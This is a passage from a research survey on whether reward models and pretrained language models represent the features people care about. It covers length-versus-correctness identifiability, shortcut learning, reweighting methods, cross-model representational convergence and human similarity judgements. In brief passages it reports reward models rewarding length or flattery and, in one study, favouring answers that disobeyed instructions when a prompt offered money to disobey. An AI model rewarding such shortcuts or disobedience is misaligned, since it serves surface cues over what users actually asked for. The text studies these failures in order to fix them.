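A learner can also go wrong by assuming that people understand their situation correctly. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

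Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the same mistake, because it assumes that the person plans with an accurate model $T$ of how actions lead to outcomes. From the behaviour $\zeta$, Rane and colleagues infer the person's own simplified model $\tilde T$ as well as the reward $R$:

$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

They also give a bound on how far performance on the real task can differ between a learner that accounts for $\tilde T$ and one that does not:

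$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1$$

$|R|^{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward, and the last factor is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action will do. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The fraction is 90 times the largest reward when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when it is 0.99. A small misunderstanding could therefore matter a great deal over a long horizon, although an upper bound doesn't show how often it will.

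The team tested the idea in three small mazes. A simulated person preferred the pink goal but did not notice passages through some of the blocks, so they reached that goal in only one maze. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for the other goal. The joint method correctly inferred the preference for pink, as did 70% of 100 human participants.

The same problem can affect a reward model. If a labeler misses a bug and chooses the faulty program, the model may learn to give bugs no weight. Copying the labeler's representation would not help, because the bug is missing from it. The model has to represent both the bug and the fact that the labeler overlooked it.

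Still, "prerequisite" overstates what the experiment shows. The researchers programmed in the one misunderstanding that mattered, and they accept that real situations involve countless more. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* also points out that systems with very different representations can behave identically, just as two different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list.

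### Can people teach enough?

The main objection to this view is that designers cannot list every feature that matters, and that learned methods have outperformed hand-built structure in chess, speech and vision. Bobu and colleagues (2024) accept that designers cannot list every such feature. Methods that inspect or edit a model's internal concepts have a similar limit. According to *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), they mostly detect concepts researchers already know about.

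This objection is strongest against fixed lists of features. Feature traces remove the need for a complete list in advance, but a user still has to teach each feature separately. Sutton's argument counts much less against similarity questions, because they don't require anyone to name a feature and a larger network could learn from the same answers. But they can require many ratings. Wynn and colleagues collected 28,000 to cover the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 actions, and a complete table for 1,000 actions would have 499,500 pairs.

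Supporters of deliberate alignment can reply that computing power grows much faster than the time people have to give feedback. End-to-end robot learning can take thousands of demonstrations per task, while a household user may offer only a few corrections. So getting more information from each piece of feedback would remain valuable however large the network became. This is a good reason to use feedback efficiently, but not necessarily to use it to align representations. If a pretrained model already encodes the distance to a laptop, a few well-chosen comparisons might be enough to make the learned reward depend on it.

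Feedback from AI systems weakens the reply further. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using written principles, so the number of comparisons no longer depends on human hours. But the labels reflect the AI's representation. Among the 20 models that Wynn and colleagues measured, GPT-4 had the highest correlation with human similarity ratings, at 0.40. Newer models may do better, but for every language model tested, the agents improved when the researchers moved the model's similarity table closer to people's ratings. An AI judge that favours long answers would also pass on that preference, however many comparisons it made.

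AI feedback can therefore relieve the shortage of labels where AI judges already agree with people for the right reasons, but developers still need human judgements to identify those cases. AI feedback also can't reveal whether a particular user wants the cup near the laptop. Human feedback on such personal preferences remains scarce, so a representation that lets a robot learn from a few answers is still useful.

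## The view that pretraining supplies the right features but preference data do not select them

A pretrained model may encode what people care about, such as whether an answer is correct, and still become a reward model that scores something else. On the third view, the mismatch arises when training ties the reward to a feature that only correlates with the right one. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues studied failed in this way.

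People who hold this view agree with advocates of deliberate alignment that developers have to intervene, but they would change the preference comparisons or the output layer before trying to change the representation.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose every response is either correct or wrong, and either long or short. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let $\ell$ be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let the reward be a weighted sum:

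$$r = w_c\,c + w_\ell\,\ell$$

In every training pair, one response is correct and long while the other is wrong and short. Annotators pick the correct, longer one 95% of the time. The two scores differ by $w_c + w_\ell$, so the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when

$$\sigma(w_c + w_\ell) = 0.95, \qquad w_c + w_\ell = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$$

The data do not constrain the weights any further. A pure correctness reward ($w_c = 2.94$, $w_\ell = 0$) and a pure length reward ($w_c = 0$, $w_\ell = 2.94$) have the same loss, both in training and on any test set built the same way. On a conflict pair, with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the scores differ by $w_c - w_\ell$. The correctness reward predicts that people will choose the correct answer 95% of the time, and the length reward predicts 5%.

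Conflict pairs settle the matter. If people choose the correct answer in 80% of them, then $w_c - w_\ell = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Combining this with the sum gives $w_c \approx 2.17$ and $w_\ell \approx 0.78$. The standard error of the difference depends on the number $n$ of conflict pairs:

$$\text{SE}(w_c - w_\ell) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.8 \times 0.2}} = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 conflict pairs, the standard error is 0.25, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. Adding a million pairs in which the longer answer is also correct would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not narrow this interval.

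Conflict pairs can also expose label bias. If the annotators cared only about correctness and made mistakes at the same rate as before, they would have chosen the correct answer in 95% of the conflict pairs too, rather than 80%. The length weight of 0.78 is therefore an accurate estimate of their own leaning towards long answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to state the general condition. To predict preferences between new texts, the training data must contain every combination of the underlying features that affect people's judgement. If two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a lot of data. For instance, questions about work tend to get formal answers, so the data contain few informal ones.

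Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out a problem with the many data sets in which users write their own prompts and then judge the replies. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, get replies full of jargon and tend to like them. A model trained on these choices could learn to predict that people in general like jargon, and more varied answers would not fix this. They recommend collecting comparisons that deliberately vary chosen features, instead of relying on whatever users happen to produce.

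### How pretraining breaks the tie

When the data do not determine the two weights, training still produces a pair of values, and these depend partly on how strongly the model encodes each feature.

Let $a_c$ be the distance the hidden state moves when a response changes from wrong to correct, and $a_\ell$ the distance it moves when a response changes from short to long. Assume the two movements are at right angles. If the scalar head puts weights $u_c$ and $u_\ell$ on these directions, then $w_c = a_c u_c$ and $w_\ell = a_\ell u_\ell$. Many heads satisfy $w_c + w_\ell = 2.94$. The minimum-norm fit is the one with the smallest $u_c^2 + u_\ell^2$, and it gives correctness this share of the reward:

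$$\frac{w_c}{w_c + w_\ell} = \frac{a_c^2}{a_c^2 + a_\ell^2}$$

Gradient descent finds this solution if the head starts at zero and the representation stays fixed. Each step changes $u_c$ in proportion to $a_c$, and the effect of $u_c$ on the reward is also proportional to $a_c$, so the strength enters as a square.

| Strength of correctness relative to length | Correctness's share of the reward | Predicted choice of the correct answer in a conflict pair |
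|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 9% |

Pretraining can therefore favour either feature. Only the ratio of their strengths matters, so a larger model that encodes both correctness and length twice as strongly would learn the same reward. On this account, scale helps if it strengthens the human-relevant feature by a larger factor than the shortcut.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive a more general form of the rule for linear classifiers. Training in effect penalizes the use of each direction in the representation, with a penalty inversely proportional to the variance of the data along that direction. Prominent features therefore receive a smaller penalty. Researchers call the tendency to rely on easily extracted features simplicity bias, and it leads to shortcut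 learning when those features are shortcuts. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks sometimes rely on the more easily extracted feature even when it predicts the label less well.

A simulation by Holstege and colleagues shows how this can happen despite conflicting examples. They generated 1,000 training examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the real feature. They also added many random noise features. An ordinary classifier used the shortcut for most examples and fitted the exceptions with the noise. A reward model's hidden state can have thousands of entries, so the head might likewise memorise a small number of conflict pairs and still score length.

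Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the representation so that no direction has more variance than another. In the simulation, it gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples. It needs no labels identifying the shortcut feature. But in the worked example, making the two strengths equal would only bring the prediction on conflict pairs to 50%, because whitening removes a bias towards prominent features but adds no evidence about which feature matters.

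The square rule applies to a head trained on a fixed representation, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole network. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses full fine-tuning in a simplified two-layer network. Depending on the size of the initial weights and the balance between layers, fine-tuning may penalise a feature less if pretraining used it heavily, which resembles the square rule. It may instead favour a solution that uses few features, or ignore pretraining. The paper also proves that a network cannot show the first two tendencies both at full strength. The same settings affected how well an image classifier generalised after fine-tuning, so two reward models with the same base model and the same comparisons could plausibly differ because of such settings.

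### How much pretraining it takes

The clearest early evidence that models learn a feature before they learn to rely on it comes from research on grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

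They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using labels that fitted two rules equally well. One rule used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other used a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so each model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

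Most of the models, including many pretrained on little text, could learn the linguistic features in control tasks where only one rule fitted the labels. But when both rules fitted, only the model pretrained on 30 billion words used the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still often used the surface rule. Models pretrained on more text also needed less conflicting evidence to switch to the linguistic rule. The team replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fitted only that rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

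These results support part of the third view and part of the case for scale. The features did become available long before the models used them, but more pretraining narrowed the gap. The comparison does not isolate the amount of text, because the models trained on more text were also allowed to be larger, and the public model was trained on additional kinds of text. The features are also simpler than correctness or honesty, for which the gap might be wider.

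Most of the models followed the linguistic rule over sentence length even without any conflicting examples, though they strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar. A reward model's reliance on answer length may therefore come more from its preference data than from a general tendency to rely on length.

Later work found that a much larger base model could still follow the shallow cue. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples in its prompt that fitted more than one rule. The model generally used sentiment rather than length to classify single sentences. But on two tasks involving pairs of texts, the base model tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while a version fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to use the meaning. That fine-tuning may have included similar tasks, so the improvement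 could reflect direct practice with the right feature, which the third view would recommend.

### Predicting which feature wins

The language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence implies another, would predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with such overlap were labeled as implications. Yet a probe could identify who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

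Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that whether a model uses the right feature depends on how easy that feature is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut. They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately needs few bits.

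They built 20 data sets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a shortcut such as sentence length, verb tense or the presence of a particular word. They varied, from 0% to 50%, the share of training sentences that had the shortcut but broke the rule. For each data set, they recorded the smallest share at which a fine-tuned model became almost perfect.

The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the less conflicting evidence the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned the right rule even if both features always occurred together. In most cases relative ease predicted the outcome better than the ease of either feature alone, which fits the minimum-norm argument, where only the ratio matters.

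Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show cause and effect, which would require making a feature easier to extract and then checking whether models use it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the finding to models trained by reinforcement learning. So a policy could develop its own shortcuts while learning from a reward model that already has some.

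In reward learning, developers could measure how easily length and correctness can be extracted from the base model before collecting comparisons. If length is much easier to extract, they should expect to need many conflict pairs. This works only for shortcuts they have thought of.

### Changing the weights and keeping the features

If a model already has the right feature, retraining its last layer should be enough to repair it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with balanced data on four standard benchmarks.

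In the usual version of the bird task, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the wrong background. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 74.9% to 92.9%. On a task of recognising blond hair, where gender was the shortcut, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains on two language tasks were smaller. Accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% for judging how two sentences relate, and from 55.6% to 70.1% for detecting toxic comments. Because the background is a useful clue in ordinary pictures, average accuracy on the bird task fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, and a developer who looked only at that average would have kept the original model.

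Retraining the last layer has limits. In one set of experiments, small networks without pretraining were trained on images of a handwritten digit above a second, more complicated image, either of which could predict the label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks ignored the second image. A new last layer could still recover the second feature when it was a digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. This suggests that training on a perfect shortcut can stop a network from learning a much harder feature well. Retraining the last layer also made an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture, but when the two conflicted, the share of images it classified by shape rose only from 21.4% to 34%. Training the whole network on images without their normal textures raised that share to 81.4%.

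Holstege and colleagues found that adding whitening can improve this method further. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to reward models. They kept the comparisons and the base model fixed and changed only how much each comparison counts. They made copies of the preferred response that kept its content but removed surface features such as formatting and wordiness. If removing these features greatly changed the reward model's score, they gave that comparison less weight in the next training step.

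This reweighting raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen3-4B from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard conflict pairs of RM-Bench. Accuracy on the easy pairs barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same pretrained features can thus support different rewards. But doubling the size of the base model helped about as much as reweighting did, and the best result is only slightly better than guessing. When the team calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts the weights were meant to detect.

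Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They are concerned that a reward model may "inherit and amplify" irrelevant signals already present in the language model, so they split the hidden state into two parts and compute the reward from only the first. They also train a second model to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever information makes the predictions accurate.

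Yang and colleagues report that the method improves accuracy and reduces sensitivity to length and flattery, without requiring those shortcuts to be named in advance. In the worked example, though, the method has no basis for putting length in the second part, which the reward cannot use. Length and correctness predict preferences equally well there, so training would push length out of that part. The improvement in practice must come from something else that separates the features, such as pairs in which they predict different preferences or a difference in how the model encodes them.

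### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers may someday want reward models to judge work that people cannot check. They would have to train the models on easier cases and hope that they learned the right rule. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of generalization across 69 distribution shifts. For each shift, they fine-tuned a reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another kind, for which the better response was known.

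Reward models initially appeared to generalize well beyond their training data. One built on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, and another trained on easy visual puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

The team then designed shifts to separate following instructions from qualities that usually go with it. When a prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey, the reward model often favoured the disobedient answer. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. On average, models with 30 billion parameters did no better on these shifts than models with 3 billion, although they did do better on the ordinary shifts.

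The reward model tended to fail where the base model gave the better answer a lower probability than the worse one. The two models' rankings agreed on 70% of the test examples, while the reward model was right on only 66%, and their mistakes overlapped more as the models grew. Clymer and colleagues first suspected that fine-tuning had taught the reward model to use the probability of the text as a shortcut, but the overlap was only weakly related to how well that shortcut worked in the training data. They suggest instead that features common in pretraining are more salient, and so more likely to end up in the reward. Their evidence for this is weak, though the suggestion fits the argument from encoding strength.

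Methods that read a direction from the model's internal activations did somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning. On the 15 hardest shifts, the best such method closed about a quarter of the gap between an untrained baseline and the model's estimated capability, compared with a twelfth for ordinary fine-tuning. That method still performed close to chance, or worse, on six of the 15. Reading the representation more directly does not help much if the training examples fit several directions equally well.

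The estimate of capability is the strongest evidence here for the third view. After fine-tuning on at most 650 examples from the new kind of task, the models were close to perfect on most of the shifts. This suggests they already had most of what they needed, although Clymer and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning can also teach new skills. But fine-tuning is an awkward remedy, because developers would not have such examples for work that nobody can check.

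## Whether large models come to represent things alike

The argument from scale assumes that large pretrained models represent the concepts people use. One reason to believe this is that separately built models seem to be developing more similar representations. If networks with different designs and training data all end up encoding the world in the same way, the world itself may determine that encoding, and the human brain, which learns about the same world, may have arrived at it too.

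Agreement between models does not show that they represent things as people do. Models may resemble one another because they share an architecture or train on the same internet text, and neither explanation applies to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states that better models should match brain activity more closely, on the explicit condition that brains share the representation on which models are converging. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity scores based on covariance cannot establish what a representation is about. Two models could agree perfectly while both encode a confident tone where people have the concept of a correct answer, and only comparisons with human judgements can rule that out.

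### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

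Researchers can't compare two hidden states entry by entry, because the entries do not correspond and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network places close together:

$$m(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, and $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in the two models. The team used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with $k = 10$. A vision model received the images and a language model received the captions. If a photo of a lighthouse and its caption have two of their ten nearest neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2.

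Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. But the scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is still well above the 0.01 (about 10/1,023) expected from unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

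Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why large models might come to represent things alike. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. If there is a best representation, a larger network can get closer to it. Networks also favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, though this bias can lead to shortcuts. They limit their argument to systems trained to do many things well, and say that a special-purpose system may rely on shortcuts. Pretraining is the broad kind of training they describe, but fine-tuning a reward model on preference comparisons is closer to training a special-purpose system.

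The hypothesis offers little help with label bias either. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to amplify biases less, by which they mean that a model's biases will more accurately reflect those in its data.

### How unrelated models can look alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. The effect is largest for global measures, which compare all pairs of items and not only close neighbours. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA):

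$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$X$ and $Y$ have one row per item and one column per entry of the hidden state, with each column's mean subtracted. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two networks produce the same table of similarities between items, up to a change of scale.

CKA can be high between two networks that have learned nothing, if their representations have enough dimensions. Suppose each network gives every item a random list of numbers. If each list has two entries, some items will point in similar directions by chance, and these pairs will differ between the networks. If each list has 10,000 entries, nearly all the items will be almost at right angles to one another. Each item then resembles only itself in both networks, so their tables of similarities between items look the same and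 CKA is high.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the items:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are effective dimensions, which roughly count the directions in which the items vary. For random lists of width $d$, this gives a chance score of about $d/(n+d)$, or close to $d/n$ when the lists are short. With 1,024 items, the chance scores are:

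| Width of both representations | Chance CKA | Chance share of ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real networks have a lower effective dimension than their width, so their chance scores are lower than these. Width can also exaggerate a genuine similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove, for a simple random model, that CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of items stays fixed, even if the true value is 0.25.

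Depth also distorts similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

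1. Compute the best score over all layer pairs, with each image matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions so that the images get random ones, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the best score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score $s$ to $\max\big((s-\tau)/(1-\tau),\,0\big)$.

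For example, a pair of small models with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 has a corrected score of 0.20. A pair of large models with a raw score of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.88 has a corrected score of 0.17. The large models look much more alike than the small ones before the correction, but slightly less alike after it.

### Agreement on neighbours and on distances

The team applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the plotted scores no longer rose steadily with scale. The correlation for shared neighbours barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The correction therefore removed most of the growth in global similarity, but every pair was still more alike than chance on both measures.

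Scores on a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances fell to about zero after correction, even though the networks still agreed on which items were neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near one another but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that agreement on relations also extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. The overlap between trees generally grew with model capacity, much as shared neighbours did.

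They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree too. Under a moderate standard, where a 10% mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to about 39%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. Under a standard ten times stricter, each kept less than 6%. The scores also rose less steeply with model capacity, which is more informative than the drop itself, since stricter standards necessarily lower the scores.

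Shi and colleagues dispute parts of both studies. They found that about 88% of the shared tree links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap between trees mostly repeats the local result. They also argue that the permutation test can hide a real trend in CKA, because the layers with the highest effective dimension tend to set the threshold even when other layers match best. For the LLaMA-1 models, correcting the best-layer score changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, although this family had only three sizes. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four model families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

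Their own results show that these trends are fragile. In the BLOOMZ family, normalising the activations differently reversed the trend at middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours.

Measured agreement also depends on the number of test items. The median neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance overlap fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so chance does not explain the remaining agreement. But an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large set, and at that finer scale the models agreed on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Reward models need to make fine distinctions because they compare answers to the same prompt. Language models may agree better with one another than with vision models. The overlap between copies of one small language model trained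 from different random seeds hardly changed as the test set grew.

### Shared encodings and shared reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

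A probe trained to predict one model's correctness predicted another's 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Erasing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but make little use of it. However, the probe barely beat guessing, so the erased directions may have been the wrong ones.

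Usama and Chang found, surprisingly, that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. This suggests that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less alike. They used ordinary CKA on only 800 problems, so the networks' width probably inflates the scores. But a measure based on shared neighbours, which width hardly affects, gave the same ordering (0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones).

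The best evidence that models share *directions* comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, November 2026). For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow found the direction in the hidden state that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They compared how these directions are arranged in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that scores zero at chance. Similarity rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, so models do not always diverge in their late layers.

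Murphy and Brostow then used some words to fit a rotation from one model to another, and applied it to the directions of other words. The rotated directions kept 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. They also rotated the direction from "dog" to "elephant" from a model trained only on text into a model that processes images, and used it to make the second model report an elephant in a photo of a dog.

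This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the directions change what the models do. But similarity stopped rising at about 1 billion parameters, so this evidence gives little reason to expect larger models to converge further. The directions also concern producing particular words, not which answer is better.

### Why shared neighbours do not fix the reward

A scalar head scores responses along a single direction in the representation, so two models can have the same neighbours for every response and still learn opposite rewards.

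Suppose the test responses form four tight groups of equal size: correct and long, correct and short, wrong and long, and wrong and short. In model A, correct and wrong responses are 3 units apart, while long and short ones are 1 unit apart. Model B reverses these distances. Within each group, both models arrange the responses in the same way. Every response's nearest neighbours are in its own group, so the two models share all their neighbours and get the maximum score of 1.

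Now train a scalar head on each model with the earlier example's comparisons, in which the correct answer is always the longer one. By the minimum-norm rule, model A's reward predicts that people will choose the correct answer in 91% of conflict pairs, and model B's predicts 9%. CKA does detect the difference:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9}{9^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.22$$

The dispute over global measures matters for reward learning because the relative distances between items help determine which feature the learned reward depends on, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for those distances.

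Convergence in distances would make models' rewards more alike, but not necessarily right. If two representations differed only by a rotation, the minimum-norm rule would give both models the same reward from the same comparisons. But both would mostly reward length if they encoded it more strongly than correctness. Models with different distances can still learn a good reward. Shi and colleagues note that a linear head can compensate for any invertible change to the representation. Models A and B could therefore both express a pure correctness reward if the comparisons selected it.

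## Whether their concepts match human concepts, and whether the match lasts

Researchers also compare models with people directly. Most of this work concerns everyday objects and which of them seem alike.

### The odd-one-out test

In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object changes which features matter. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which is closer to milk. Across many triplets, the choices show which features people use without anyone having to name them.

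The main data set covers 1,854 objects from a collection called THINGS and now contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 online workers. To give a model the same test, researchers often compute the similarity between its representations $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two objects:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|_2\,\|x_j\|_2}$$

In each triplet of objects, the two most similar form a pair, and the remaining one is the model's odd one out. If a model gives cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, and neither scores above 0.2 with a candelabra, it picks the candelabra. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's pick matches a person's.

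Guessing is right 33.3% of the time. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree about triplets such as knife, table and candelabra. From 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, the data set's creators estimated that even a perfect predictor would be right only about 67% of the time.

### What language models learn about objects

Pretraining on text alone produces much of the structure in people's answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied base models in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave one model, LLaMA3-70B, descriptions paired with the words they define, then a new description, such as one of the moon. They treated the hidden state from which the model predicted the missing word as its representation of the concept. With 24 example pairs, the model produced the right word 89% of the time.

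These hidden states predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. They also placed 91% of the objects in the same broad category as people did. When the team used them to rate objects on features such as an animal's speed or a vehicle's size, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature.

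The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which is unsurprising because the people saw photographs and the model read text. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar divide across about 4,442 words. They also caution that a model does not necessarily draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text, so their study shows only that human-like structure is available.

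Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, had models answer the odd-one-out question. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures, and each answered 4.7 million triplets. From each model's answers, the team derived 66 dimensions that describe every object. Most of the dimensions are easy to label, such as "food-related".

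Of these dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a lenient standard, because a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The paper's accuracy figures of 56.7% and 63.4% measure how well the 66 dimensions predict the models' choices rather than people's.

A scalar head takes the model's hidden state as its input, not its answers, so it matters whether the two agree. For Llama 3.1, Du and colleagues found that similarities computed from the answers and from the hidden states matched people's about equally well (correlations of 0.51 and 0.49), but had a correlation of only 0.55 with each other. A model can therefore give human-like answers about which objects are similar while its hidden states arrange those objects differently.

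### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models and people group things for the same reasons. They used data from classic psychology experiments in which people had sorted items into categories and rated how typical each item was (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). The models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance, but people's typicality ratings were only weakly related to where the models placed items within a category.

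The researchers scored each grouping by its cost:

$$L = \underbrace{\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

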